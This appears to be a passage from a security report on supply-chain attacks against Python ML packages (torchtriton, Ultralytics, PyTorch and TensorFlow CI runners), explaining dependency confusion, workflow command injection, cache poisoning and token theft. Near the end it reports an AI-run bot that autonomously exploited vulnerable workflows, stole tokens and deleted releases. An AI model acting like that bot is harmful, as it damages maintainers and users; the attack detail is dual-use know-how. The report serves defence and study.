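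That explanation does not account for everything the program took. A Git configuration usually contains the developer's name and email address, which would have helped to identify an employer. A private SSH key would add almost nothing to that, but it lets whoever holds it log in to other machines. The notice on the domain also misled victims by mentioning only metadata. The program was built to avoid detection as well. According to a news report quoted by ReversingLabs, its code was obfuscated and it used known techniques for evading analysis in virtual machines. Its use of DNS is weaker evidence against the explanation, since Birsan's test packages had reported back the same way.

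Experts disagreed about how to classify the incident. Yotam Perkal of the security company Rezilion did not consider it malicious, because the uploader had reported the problem before it became public, but he thought it had crossed an ethical line. Tzachi Zornstain of Checkmarx, also a security company, said that calling yourself a researcher does not give you permission to do this. Some commentators called PyTorch's warning a false alarm. Ducklin disagreed, because the program had deliberately taken people's data and sent it in a form that others could read.

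The bug reports make it plausible that the uploader was hoping for rewards like those Birsan received. This motive would have made little difference to the victims, because nobody has verified that the uploader deleted the data, and deletion would not have removed any copies that others recorded in transit.

### What has changed by 2026

Stufft wrote *PEP 708* two months after the attack, with `torchtriton` as his main example. He proposed that indexes publish which projects belong together. The operator of an index could state that its copy of a project extends the one on PyPI. A project's owner could also list all the indexes where the project appears, but an installer would trust the list only if all those indexes agreed. If an installer found the same name on two indexes with nothing to link them, it would stop with an error.

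Under Stufft's proposal, pip would have found `torchtriton` on both indexes in December 2022 and refused to install either copy. The attacker could have claimed on PyPI that PyTorch's index also hosted the project, but PyTorch would not have confirmed this on its own index. Stufft acknowledges that the attacker could still have broken installation for everyone until somebody removed the fake package or users specified which index pip should use.

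The proposal was provisionally accepted in 2023, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip implemented it, but only PyPI did. By 2026, project owners had made 880 entries in the new field. Of these, 813 pointed to a source code repository, which was not the field's purpose, and only 13 pointed to another package index. Seven of those 13 came from one user, and most of the other six were broken links.

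Paul Moore, who was responsible for the decision, rejected *PEP 708* in April 2026. In his *Proposal* (2026), he argued that an unused security standard was holding up other solutions. Others in the discussion said that indexes like PyTorch's had little reason to publish the information until installers read it, which installers had little reason to do until it was published. The developer who had added the feature to PyPI had also meant to add it to pip, but ran out of time and funding.

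Installers have moved towards index priority instead, where the user puts the indexes in order. Astral's uv works this way by default. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, uv stops at the first index that has the package and considers only the versions there. The document cites the `torchtriton` attack as an example of what this is meant to prevent. PyPI comes last unless the user changes the order. In the example above, uv would find 2.0.0 on PyTorch's index and would not consider 3.0.0 on PyPI.

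This rule can block legitimate installs. PyTorch's index also carries a few common packages such as NumPy, sometimes only in old versions. In *uv*, Arampatzis describes a project that needed a newer NumPy, but uv found an old version on PyTorch's index and did not check PyPI. Arampatzis gives `unsafe-best-match` as the solution, a setting that makes uv compare versions across all indexes, much as pip does. This solves the NumPy problem but brings back the risk of dependency confusion for every package in the project.

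A narrower solution is to mark PyTorch's index as "explicit", as Astral's PyTorch guide does. uv then uses that index only for packages the user has assigned to it and gets everything else from PyPI. However, a user in 2022 would have had to assign both `torch` and `torchtriton` to PyTorch's index. If the user had assigned only `torch`, uv would have looked for `torchtriton` on PyPI alone and found only the malicious package, whatever its version number.

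pip has kept its old rule, and its documentation still described it in July 2026. According to Moore, its developers plan to add index priority. Ashutosh0x (2026), in *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion*, proposed code for such an option in January, but even that version would leave the present behaviour as the default. NVIDIA employees have separately proposed, in *PEP 766*, that all installers should use the same terms and rules for index priority.

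PyTorch's *Get Started* page now uses `--index-url` in its commands for particular GPUs, so pip searches only PyTorch's index. This blocks the attacker's method, but it works only if that index also carries everything `torch` depends on, so the team must maintain its mirror. People who add PyPI back to get other packages in the same command are exposed again.

### Reserving names

The simplest protection is to register a name on PyPI before anyone else does, because this works for users who never change their settings. NVIDIA already did this for its CUDA packages, according to a reply on PyTorch's forum. The placeholder needs a low version number so that pip still installs the real package. But the project has to register every name on its index, including each new dependency, and one omission is enough for an attack. Stufft warns that some names are too generic to reserve and that some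 indexes' rules forbid reserving names without using them.

A later case suggests that people still look for such gaps around machine learning software. OSV's *MAL-2025-2935* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a PyPI package called `amzn-aws-glue-ml-libs-python`, whose name suggests a machine learning library for an Amazon service. The package contacted an outside server when someone installed or imported it, and did nothing else. The database classifies it as dependency confusion and probably a security test. This case was much less serious than the PyTorch attack and did not involve a framework's public index. How many gaps remain on those indexes is unknown, but anyone, including an attacker, could look for them by comparing the names on an index with those on PyPI.

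### Why signing would not have stopped the attack

PyPI did not yet offer trusted publishing or attestations in December 2022, but these features alone would not have stopped the attack. The attacker owned `torchtriton` on PyPI, so they could have given version 3.0.0 a valid attestation from their own repository. Even if PyTorch had also signed its version 2.0.0, pip would still have chosen the attacker's package because it had the higher version number.

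A verifier would have rejected the fake `torchtriton` only if someone had configured it to expect PyTorch's identity. Users had asked for `torch`, and many had probably never heard of `torchtriton`. A dependency entry in a Python package normally specifies a name and acceptable versions, but not the publisher. Hashes recorded from the genuine file before the attack would have blocked the fake, because pip discards files with the wrong hash before it compares version numbers.

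## The hijacked Ultralytics releases of December 2024

Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of the object-recognition library Ultralytics. The attacker released them under the project's real name after breaking into its pipeline, whereas the `torchtriton` attacker had needed only an unclaimed name on PyPI. According to ReversingLabs, Ultralytics had been downloaded about 60 million times by then.

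Ultralytics' own publishing workflow published the first two versions, with valid attestations. The attacker uploaded the other two directly, using an old publishing token that still worked. The times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) and are in UTC.

| Version | Available on PyPI | Published through | Attestation | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51, to 5 December, 09:15 | The project's workflow | Valid | Mined cryptocurrency |
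| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 to 13:47 | The project's workflow | Valid | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 to 10:08 | Old token | None | Sent out environment variables |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 to 10:09 | Old token | None | Mined cryptocurrency |

The two versions in between, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, were clean, although OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) lists them as affected.

### A flaw that came back

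The attacker got in through a flaw that Ultralytics had already fixed once. The project keeps some pipeline steps shared by several workflows in a separate repository, `ultralytics/actions`. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that outsiders could make one of these steps run commands of their choosing, and confirmed it in a test repository by opening a pull request from another account. In an advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-7x29-qqmq-v6qc* (2024), he warned that an attacker could steal secrets from any workflow that used the step with a certain trigger.

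Ultralytics released a fix on 14 August 2024, the day the advisory came out. Ten days later, a new version of the shared steps brought the flaw back. StepSecurity, which sells pipeline monitoring, traced this to a single commit and described the flaw's return as an accident. The flaw remained for more than three months.

### How a branch name became a command

Ultralytics tidied the code in each pull request with a workflow, `format.yml`, that used the `pull_request_target` trigger. Workflows that test outsiders' pull requests normally use `pull_request`, which withholds the project's secrets from them. GitHub offers `pull_request_target` for tasks that need more access, such as labelling a pull request or producing a report that depends on a private server. According to GitHub (2026), this trigger gives the workflow the repository's own access token, its secrets and the cache of its default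 branch, which is usually the main line of development.

Legit Security's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* explains that the trigger is risky but does no harm by itself, because the project's maintainers still decide which steps run. Harm becomes possible when one of those steps uses something the outsider controls, such as the proposed code or, in Ultralytics' case, the name of the branch it came from.

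To tidy a pull request, the shared step had to download the contributor's branch, so its command contained a placeholder for the branch name. GitHub fills in such placeholders before it passes the command to the shell, the program that executes it. The shell receives a single piece of text, with nothing to mark which part came from the contributor. This allows command injection, in which someone puts shell syntax in the branch name and the shell executes it.

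Putting quotation marks around the placeholder does not help, because the name can contain a closing quotation mark, as Woodruff (2025) points out in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*. The usual fix, which Khan's advisory also recommended, is to store the name in an environment variable so that the shell reads it as data. The mistake is easy to make, even for people who work on package security. Python Security's *Vulnerability in GitHub Actions workflow for PyPI* describes the same kind of injection, also through a branch name, in PyPI's own repository.

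The attacker needed both weaknesses. If `format.yml` had used the ordinary trigger, the injected command would have run on a machine with no secrets worth stealing. Safe handling of the branch name in the shared step would have prevented the command from running at all, even in the privileged workflow.

Snyk's timeline shows somebody testing the attack from one GitHub account on the evening of 3 December. The next day, at 19:33 and 19:57, another account opened two draft pull requests whose branch names contained a command for the runner to download and execute a script. The attacker later deleted the script, but GitGuardian recovered a copy from its archive of public GitHub activity, according to *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*. GitGuardian believes the script for the other pull request never reached GitHub, so the attacker probably needed only one attempt.

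Nobody has established who the attacker was. Ultralytics traced the account behind the two pull requests to Hong Kong. ReversingLabs noticed that the account had been inactive from the end of August until December. This could mean that someone had taken it over, though ReversingLabs warns against drawing that conclusion.

StepSecurity reproduced the break-in on a clone of the repository, where `format.yml` ran the injected command and exposed the job's access token and cache credentials. This is good evidence that the attacker got in through that workflow. An early analysis, Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, attributed the breach to a different workflow, which published the project's documentation and ran on the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. But a workflow started by that trigger from an outsider's fork would not have given the attacker the access they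 later used.

### From the formatting job to the release

The attacker could now run code in a job that tidied pull requests. That job could not use trusted publishing because its workflow, `format.yml`, was not the one Ultralytics had registered with PyPI. The attacker also could not leave a program on the runner, because GitHub's runners start clean for each job. The attacker's code had to reach the publishing job to get into an official release.

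The malicious code reached the Ultralytics releases through the build cache, a route the TanStack attackers also used in 2026. GitHub keeps the caches of different branches apart, so a run on the main branch does not restore files from an ordinary contributor's branch. However, a `pull_request_target` job runs as part of the default branch even when a stranger triggers it, so trusted jobs on that branch can restore whatever it saves to the cache. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) criticizes GitHub's interface for not showing when a cache entry came from a job that handled untrusted input.

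Ultralytics' publishing workflow restored pip's cache before it built the package. Files the attacker had planted in the cache ran during the build and added the miner to the package. The job then signed and uploaded the package as usual.

Khan (2024) had described this technique, cache poisoning, seven months earlier in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*. He had been dismissing some workflows that ran outsiders' code as false alarms because they had no secrets and could not change the repository, but then he realised that they could still write to the cache. In March 2024, with Google's permission, he tried this on the real repository of Angular, Google's web framework. It worked, but it broke Angular's builds because the file he had planted was a few days out of date. In a repository belonging to the security company Chainguard, he found a way to get from a restricted job to a release job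 with access to a signing key.

Khan also told GitHub that the credential for writing to the cache remained valid for six hours, even after the job finished. GitHub replied that this did not present a significant security risk. By January 2025, jobs could no longer write to the cache after they ended, which makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

Khan published his method in full. The script that GitGuardian recovered is a copy of his demonstration and uses the same tool to search for the same cache credentials.

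The attacker also had to start a release. According to Woodruff, the publishing workflow ran on every push but published only if the push came from Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics. The push that released 8.3.41 came from the project's bot account, and that condition had been deleted from the workflow. Woodruff believes that the attacker did this with the bot's access token, which the formatting job had been given, and Khan reached the same conclusion. GitGuardian writes that the attacker did not directly use their write access to the repository, which is hard to reconcile with the edited workflow.

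The bot's token was therefore also part of the attack chain. The miner never appeared in the public repository, according to OSV's advisory, but the change to the publishing workflow was visible there. Anyone who reviewed changes to that file could have seen that the bot was now allowed to publish.

### How users discovered it

The first sign of trouble came at 23:46 on 4 December, less than three hours after the release, when a user reported that Google Colab had blocked their account for mining cryptocurrency. Colab is an online service for running Python code, and its automatic abuse detection had flagged the miner. The user had no reason to suspect Ultralytics.

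At 05:34 the next morning, a developer reported that version 8.3.41 on PyPI contained code that was not on GitHub. The developer had compared the two, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. A minute later, someone reported mining by an add-on for ComfyUI, an image-generation program. At 07:50 another user complained that their processor was running at 100%. The Colab report came almost six hours before the ComfyUI report, although Wiz credits the ComfyUI report with raising the first alarm.

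Version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI until 09:15, nine and a half hours after the Colab report. At 12:46 Jocher started the release of 8.3.42, which was meant to be the safe replacement but contained the same miner, probably because the cache was still poisoned. Khan notes that a poisoned entry can remain in use for months unless somebody with write access deletes it. The attacker did not have to do anything for this release, and users who updated promptly to remove the malware installed it again.

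Version 8.3.42 was also removed after an hour. Jocher said the malicious code appeared to have entered through the PyPI deployment workflow. Ultralytics stopped its automatic releases and published a clean version, 8.3.43, the same day.

None of these reports gives the number of infected machines. ComfyUI says the miner in the first two versions ran only on Mac and Linux, probably because the attacker was targeting servers. Several popular ComfyUI add-ons depended on Ultralytics, which was not part of ComfyUI itself. Updating an add-on usually didn't change its dependencies, so ComfyUI expected most victims to be people who had installed a new add-on while the bad versions were available. It changed its add-on manager to warn them and to keep Ultralytics at version 8.3.40.

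### The token that still worked

Ultralytics had moved to trusted publishing before the attack, but the token it had used until then was still valid and stored among its GitHub secrets. The maintainers fixed the injection flaw and banned the account behind the pull requests, but they did not revoke the token. Early on Saturday 7 December, about 36 hours after 8.3.42 was removed, the attacker used the token to upload 8.3.45 from outside the pipeline, and 8.3.46 followed 45 minutes later.

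How the attacker obtained this token is less certain than most accounts suggest. Woodruff lists it among the secrets taken from the formatting job, but the script that GitGuardian recovered searched only for cache credentials. StepSecurity examined a different script, probably from an earlier attempt by the same attacker, which collected every secret in the job. Khan pointed out that whoever controlled the bot could also have edited a workflow to reveal any secret in the repository.

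If the attacker already had the token on 4 December, they could have uploaded a malicious version immediately, without poisoning the cache. They needed cache poisoning only to get malware into a release made by the project's own workflow, and they needed the token only after the maintainers had closed that route. Either method was enough to reach users, so fixing only one left the project open to attack.

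The malicious code in 8.3.45 ran as soon as a program imported the library. It sent the machine's environment variables and a list of files in the working directory to a free web service that records incoming requests. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found the service's address in the package and could read the recorded requests.

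The first request from a Linux machine arrived 51 seconds after the upload. Within another 43 seconds there were 100 requests, the most that the free service would keep. Each import sent two requests, so these represent about 50 imports, from only 24 network addresses. Of the 100 requests, 44 came from GitHub Actions, so build servers had evidently installed the new release before any person could have looked at it.

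Woodruff later said that everyone had been very lucky, because the attacker had done something "relatively harmless and noisy". That description fits the three versions with a miner, which were easy to notice because they used so much processing power, but it understates the danger of 8.3.45, which stole environment variables. These often hold passwords and access keys. The limit of 100 requests kept the theft small. Schulz and colleagues believe that the attacker used 8.3.45 to find out what kinds of machine would install the package before releasing the next miner, which ran only on Linux.

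Khan announced at 04:00 that both new versions were malicious, but they remained on PyPI for another six hours. He had also said that Ultralytics should assume the attacker had all its secrets and replace them, and that he was shocked it had not done so immediately.

### The dispute over provenance

In Ultralytics' security advisory, Jocher wrote that the incident appeared to be a sophisticated attack that had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that Woodruff, an engineering director at Trail of Bits, rejected the claims that the attack was sophisticated and that it had bypassed signing.

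Woodruff answered that the project's workflow had produced valid attestations for the first two versions and PyPI had verified them, so nobody had bypassed the signing. The attack was unsophisticated in most respects. The attacker had used a ready-made script against a publicly known weakness and got in through a kind of injection documented since at least 2021. PyPI also concluded in its own analysis that the attacker had not exploited any security flaw in PyPI.

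Woodruff and PyPI had an interest in defending a system they had helped build and had launched only a month earlier. But the attestations and Sigstore's log are public, so others can check their account.

The attestations for 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 recorded the project's workflow, the exact source commit and a signed timestamp. This ruled out a stolen token for these two versions. The source at that commit did not contain the malware, so it must have been added during the build, which supported Khan's theory that the attacker had poisoned the cache. The attestations did not show that the cache was the cause, because they do not record what a job restores from it.

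Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, so PyPI's staff concluded that someone had uploaded the files with a token. If the project had not used attestations at all, investigators would have had to rely on logs held by PyPI and GitHub and on whatever the attacker had not deleted.

The records therefore contradict Jocher on the first two versions. If the attacker had bypassed the signing, these releases would have had no attestation, or one from a different workflow. His wording fits the last two versions somewhat better, because the attacker avoided signing by uploading them with the token. PyPI allows that because attestations are optional, and the token worked only because Ultralytics had never revoked it.

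The attestations were accurate but did not protect anyone in December 2024. A user who checked 8.3.41 would have found a valid signature from the right repository and workflow on a file that contained a cryptocurrency miner. Khan had warned of this in May. He used a poisoned cache to build a small demonstration program that had valid signed provenance but printed different text from what its source code specified. He concluded that users could detect such tampering only by taking the finished program apart.

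The tampering was fairly easy to spot in Ultralytics because its wheel contains ordinary Python files that anyone can compare with the ones on GitHub. Similar tampering would be much harder to spot in PyTorch's wheels, which are mostly compiled code.

A rule like pnpm's, which blocks unsigned releases from a project that has signed earlier ones, would have blocked 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. It might also have blocked 8.3.47, the next clean version. According to Snyk's *Malicious Embedded Code Affecting ultralytics package*, Ultralytics uploaded 8.3.47 by hand to avoid its compromised pipeline, so that version presumably had no attestation either.

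### Changes at PyPI and GitHub

PyPI considered revoking unused tokens after a project has moved to trusted publishing. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, explains that this is difficult because trusted publishing does not work on every platform, so some projects have good reason to use both methods. PyPI's contributors discussed revoking a token only if it had gone unused for some time and the project had recently published without it.

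PyPI also noticed that Ultralytics' workflow used a GitHub environment, which can make a release wait for approval, but that the project had not configured PyPI to require that environment. PyPI says this made no difference to the attack. A strict approval rule might have stopped the bot from releasing 8.3.41, but Jocher released 8.3.42 himself and would presumably have approved it.

People still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to Ultralytics. Woodruff attributed the attack largely to the project's poor security practices. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* argues that the maintainers had done nothing unusual, since their workflows looked like thousands of others and like the examples in GitHub's documentation. It blames GitHub for offering convenient features that become dangerous when combined, and for refusing to change the defaults because that would break existing workflows.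 Both arguments have some merit. Ultralytics had received a specific warning and left a stolen token active, which no default setting at GitHub could have prevented. But Khan had also warned GitHub about the cache, and the company left the central weakness in place for two more years.

GitHub changed two defaults in June 2026, about six weeks after an attacker used cache poisoning against TanStack. The first change is that `checkout`, GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository's code, no longer fetches an outsider's code by default in a `pull_request_target` workflow. This would not have helped Ultralytics, because its shared step downloaded the branch with its own command, and GitHub states that the new rule does not cover such commands.

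The other change, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), stops workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the default branch's cache, though they can still read it. If this rule had been in place in 2024, the formatting job could not have planted anything for the publishing job to restore. But the attacker would still have had the bot's token, and workflows triggered by a push can still write to the cache. Anyone able to push as the bot could have poisoned the cache that way or edited the publishing workflow again.

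## Break-ins by security researchers through self-hosted runners

The Ultralytics attacker had to plant code in the build cache because GitHub's own runners start clean for each job. On many self-hosted runners, an intruder can stay on the machine after a job ends. In the summer of 2023, Adnan Khan, who later published the cache-poisoning method, and John Stawinski, his colleague at the security company Praetorian, broke into well-known projects this way and reported the flaws for rewards. Praetorian says the campaign produced dozens of reports and earned more than $250,000.

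The researchers' targets included PyTorch and the repository from which GitHub builds its own runners. They also worked out an attack on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, but decided not to carry it out.

### Why frameworks run their own machines

AI companies often run their own machines because GitHub's free runners lack the computing power they need, according to Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*. PyTorch's machines in 2023 included servers for testing on AMD GPUs, an ARM64 Linux machine, an Intel machine labelled "benchmark" and a Windows machine. TensorFlow had its own runners for building on ARM processors.

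Such hardware is expensive, so a project with only a few of these machines tends to leave them running and share them among many workflows. Khan writes in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that following GitHub's standard instructions for adding a runner also produces a persistent one. A job on a persistent runner can leave a program running after the job ends, or replace a tool that later jobs will use.

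An ephemeral runner handles one job and is then removed, along with anything an intruder left on it. But during that job, the intruder's code can reach any internal network the machine is connected to. Khan also says that he and Stawinski found ways to exploit ephemeral self-hosted runners.

GitHub's documentation recommends self-hosted runners only for private repositories, because anyone can propose code to a public one. Maintainers of open-source frameworks that need GPUs cannot easily follow that advice.

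### The contributor-approval rule

A pull request can change any file in a repository, including the workflows. With the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the pull request's version of the workflow. An outsider can therefore edit a harmless formatting check to run their own script on a self-hosted runner that normally never handles strangers' code.

The main obstacle is a setting that makes GitHub wait for a maintainer to approve a workflow run. In 2023, the default setting required approval only for people who had never contributed to the project. Once the maintainers had merged a single change from an account, GitHub ran the workflows in that account's later pull requests without approval. Khan qualified as a contributor to GitHub's own repository by correcting one character.

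Under this default, maintainers who accept one small change also give its author lasting permission to run code on the project's machines. Khan insists that the GitHub employees who approved and merged his correction did nothing wrong. Willison (2024) suggested that GitHub make it more obvious to maintainers when an approval has this effect.

A stricter setting requires approval for everyone outside the project. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on build pipelines that use AI agents, describes approval as an effective barrier because no job starts without it. But once a maintainer approves a run, the setting does not limit what the code can do. An attacker could hide a harmful script in a large, otherwise useful pull request and hope the maintainer misses it.

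### The PyTorch break-in

Stawinski and Khan found PyTorch with Gato, a scanning tool that Praetorian had released in January 2023. Gato, which reads a project's workflow files and public run logs, identified several persistent self-hosted runners at PyTorch. The two then saw in old pull requests that workflows from earlier contributors had run without approval, which suggested that PyTorch used the default setting. They submitted a correction for a typo in a documentation file, and PyTorch's maintainers merged it.

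Their next pull request contained an altered workflow that sent jobs to three of PyTorch's machines. They marked the pull request as a draft so the maintainers would not receive a notification. On each machine, the job installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program and connected it to the researchers' own private GitHub organisation, from which they could send commands. PyTorch's machines already ran this program and communicated with GitHub, so security software and firewalls were unlikely to block it. On a machine for testing AMD GPUs, the researchers confirmed they had full administrator rights.

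The researchers did not yet have any of PyTorch's secrets, because GitHub withholds them from jobs started by an outsider's pull request. So they waited on the machine until it ran a job for PyTorch itself. GitHub gives every job an access token that expires when the job ends, and the standard step for downloading the repository's code saves that token on the machine by default. The token they took gave them write access to the repository. PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, so they could always get another when it expired.

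The researchers first used the token to delete the logs of their own pull request. They then changed the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release on GitHub to include Stawinski's name. This showed that an attacker could have added a malicious file to the release, with instructions to install it.

Some of the most valuable secrets belonged to workflows that ran on GitHub's clean machines, which the researchers had not compromised. Their stolen token did not let them edit workflow files, but it let them create a branch and start a workflow there. One weekly workflow ran a script stored outside the workflow folder. The researchers changed that script on their own branch, under the name of a bot that was often active in the repository, and started the workflow. Their code wrote two bot accounts' encrypted access tokens to the log. The researchers copied the tokens and deleted the log. A similar attack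 gave them keys to PyTorch's Amazon Web Services storage.

| Stolen secret | What it gave access to | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens of individual jobs | Releases, branches and workflows in the main repository | Renamed a release, deleted logs and ran code on their own branch |
| Access tokens of two bot accounts | More than 93 PyTorch repositories, many of them private, with administrator rights over several | Listed what the tokens could reach |
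| Amazon Web Services keys | Cloud storage containing PyTorch releases | Listed the files and confirmed that they could write there |

The researchers believed they could also have added code to PyTorch's main branch, which requires a second account to approve each change. They could have proposed a change from one bot's account, approved it from another's, and told a third bot to merge it. They based this on earlier pull requests and did not try it.

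The researchers also did not know who or what downloaded releases from the cloud storage, so it is uncertain how many users a malicious file there would have reached. If the storage supplied PyTorch's own package index, an altered wheel could have reached PyPI, because PyTorch's release scripts copy approved wheels from the index to PyPI. But none of the secrets that the researchers named was a PyPI publishing token. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* described a possible "massive supply chain compromise". The evidence that this was possible is good for people who download from GitHub or the cloud storage, but weaker for the many who use pip.

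### Meta's response

The researchers reported the flaw to Meta on 9 August 2023, and Meta passed it to the product team the next day. On 16 October Meta said it considered the problem mitigated. The researchers disagreed and kept asking for updates until 15 December, when Meta awarded them $5,000, plus 10% because the payment was late.

Marcus Young had reported PyTorch's runners before the researchers did, and received $10,000 earlier in 2023 for getting his code to run on one of them. He did not go on to steal secrets from other jobs, but his report showed that outsiders could run code on PyTorch's hardware. The researchers thought PyTorch should have locked down its runners after that.

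PyTorch still did not require approval for every outsider's pull request. It introduced several other controls instead, but the researchers had not examined them closely enough to judge them when they published their account in January 2024. PyTorch may have chosen this approach because it had about 3,500 contributors, and approving every outside run by hand would have meant a lot of work and longer waits for test results. Its protection therefore depends on controls that are harder for outsiders to check than a single setting.

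### GitHub's runner images and TensorFlow

Khan had tried the method on GitHub a few weeks before the PyTorch report. The repository `actions/runner-images` contains the code for the system images that GitHub loads onto its hosted runners. Malicious code in those images could have reached nearly every project that builds on GitHub, including projects that avoid self-hosted runners. From February 2023, the repository used persistent self-hosted runners with the default approval setting.

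GitHub merged Khan's correction on 20 July 2023, and he attacked the next day, shortly before a scheduled nightly build. He took an access token with full write permission from that build. He also found the administrator login for the system that manages GitHub's virtual Macs. He confirmed that he could reach the system's login page, but did not log in because he already had enough evidence for a critical report.

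Khan submitted his report on 22 July, and GitHub made its first changes three days later. He had access to one of the machines for five days in total, and GitHub had not detected him before his report. He received $20,000 in November.

Khan is certain that he could have merged code into the repository's main branch. He thinks nobody would probably have noticed before the next weekly image release, because the code changed so quickly, but he says only GitHub knows whether a later check would have kept the altered image out of use.

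To avoid the risk of disrupting Google's systems, Khan and Stawinski based their report on public workflow files, logs and old pull requests, without accessing TensorFlow's machines. These records showed that several workflows shared a persistent runner named `runner6` and that some pull requests from contributors had run without approval. A workflow that published TensorFlow's wheels for ARM processors ran on the same kind of machine and used a PyPI publishing token. An intruder could have waited for that job, copied the token and uploaded a malicious TensorFlow release.

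This was a more direct route to pip users than any the researchers demonstrated at PyTorch, but they never tested it. Trusted publishing would not have blocked it, because an intruder already on the machine could also have used the short-lived token.

Google accepted the reported flaw as critical on 14 August, two weeks after receiving the report. TensorFlow began requiring approval for all outside pull requests and gave workflows on self-hosted runners read-only tokens. According to Praetorian, the approval change blocked the attack in August, although Google did not mark the report as fixed until December.

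Google acted faster on a written description than Meta did on a completed break-in. The researchers had gone so far into PyTorch because companies often gave ambiguous answers to reports that showed only access to a runner. Their experience with Google suggests that some companies do not need such proof, and that how a company handles reports matters at least as much as how dramatic the evidence is.

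### From demonstrations to real attacks

A break-in on a live system is stronger evidence than a list of risky settings because it tests every step of the attack against whatever monitoring the owner has. At PyTorch and GitHub, nobody stopped the researchers. But they chose targets where conditions suited the attack, so their success rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable the average project is. It also doesn't show how often criminals use the same method.

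In a talk at the PyCon conference, Nesbitt (2026) listed ten compromises involving GitHub workflows between November 2024 and May 2026. Six led to malicious releases on PyPI. He does not identify a self-hosted runner as the entry point in any of them. Most attackers used the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger, hijacked a shared workflow step or had a stolen token.

One possible reason is that these methods need less preparation. A stranger can exploit a badly written `pull_request_target` workflow in minutes, without first getting a typo fix accepted and then waiting for the right job. Some attacks through self-hosted runners may also have gone unnoticed, since Khan and Stawinski were able to delete the most obvious evidence of theirs at both PyTorch and GitHub.

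Researchers also stop before they harm users, so their work cannot show what an attacker would do with stolen credentials. Attackers who steal credentials do not always publish a malicious release. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who altered workflows in many repositories to send out publishing tokens. They obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which has since invalidated them.

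Stawinski described scrolling through PyTorch's more than 70 workflows as one of the hardest parts of the operation. In early 2026, an AI-run bot searched for vulnerable workflows on its own. According to StepSecurity, it scanned repositories for 47 vulnerability patterns and tried to exploit what it found. Its seven known targets included a Microsoft AI project and Trivy, a security scanner through which attackers later reached LiteLLM's secrets. The bot's own log recorded five successful sessions in two days.

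InfoQ (2026) reports that the bot's code ran in Trivy's pipeline for more than five minutes, in a step that normally takes seconds. Nineteen minutes later, someone was using a stolen access token to push commits. The attacker made the repository private and deleted 178 releases. In another project, the attacker spent 18 hours refining the code before it worked. Because so much of the search is automated, a project can no longer rely on obscurity or complexity to keep attackers from studying it.

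### How common unsafe workflows are

The news site OODA Loop reported that the researchers had found thousands of other repositories vulnerable to the attack they used on PyTorch. Later surveys do not update that figure, because they count flaws in public workflow files, whereas the approval rule is a setting that only a repository's owners can see. An attacker can often infer the setting for one project from its old pull requests, as Khan and Stawinski did, but doing so reliably for hundreds of thousands of projects is much harder. The surveys also do not report machine learning projects separately.

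Nesbitt's survey is the one most closely tied to the packages that pip users install. In May 2026 he scanned the 152,000 GitHub repositories that had workflows and that he could link to packages on PyPI. He used zizmor, Woodruff's tool for finding security flaws in workflow files.

| Flaw | Repositories with at least one case |
|---|---|
| A workflow sets no limits on its access token | 102,235 |
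| A workflow uses someone else's step by a label that its owner can move to different code | 85,774 |
| A workflow inserts text directly into a command | 21,166 |
| A privileged job restores a cache that a less trusted job can write to | 15,371 |
| A workflow uses a trigger that gives it the repository's own privileges | 7,025 |

Nesbitt describes these counts as an upper bound on what attackers could exploit, because a setting outside the file may block an attack. He found that 1,396 of the about 21,000 repositories in the third row inserted text that an outsider could control, 99 of them in workflows that always have access to secrets. In ten, the same job also held a stored PyPI token and an access token that could write to the repository. By contrast, 1,348 repositories combined a privileged trigger with an unsafe cache, the two flaws behind the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks.

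The zizmor scan had also flagged the line that attackers exploited three weeks later, in April 2026, to hijack the Python package `elementary-data`. The workflow inserted the text of a public comment into a command. An attacker posted a comment containing code, and ten minutes later a malicious release was on PyPI. The workflow had set no limits on its access token, so the injected code could write to the repository.

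Workflows outside Python also often lack permission limits. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no explicit permissions in 71.2% of the workflows it analysed, and warned that GitHub then gives the job full write access. Nesbitt more precisely describes write access as the default for repositories created before February 2023. PyTorch and TensorFlow are older than that, so their workflows would have had broad permissions unless someone had restricted them.

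Many projects do not follow GitHub's security advice. *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026) examined 338,812 public repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Only 7.1% named reviewers for changes to particular files, which can protect workflows from unnoticed edits. Among repositories that used third-party steps, 16.2% safely locked all of them to a particular version. The most common practice was keeping outsiders' text out of commands, which 52.9% of repositories did where it applied.

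More popular projects did not do noticeably better. Kubo and colleagues surveyed 102 developers and found that many of those who did not follow a practice had never heard of it, as many as 71.6% for one practice. This supports the researchers' complaint that people leave insecure defaults in place, since people are unlikely to change a setting they have never heard of.

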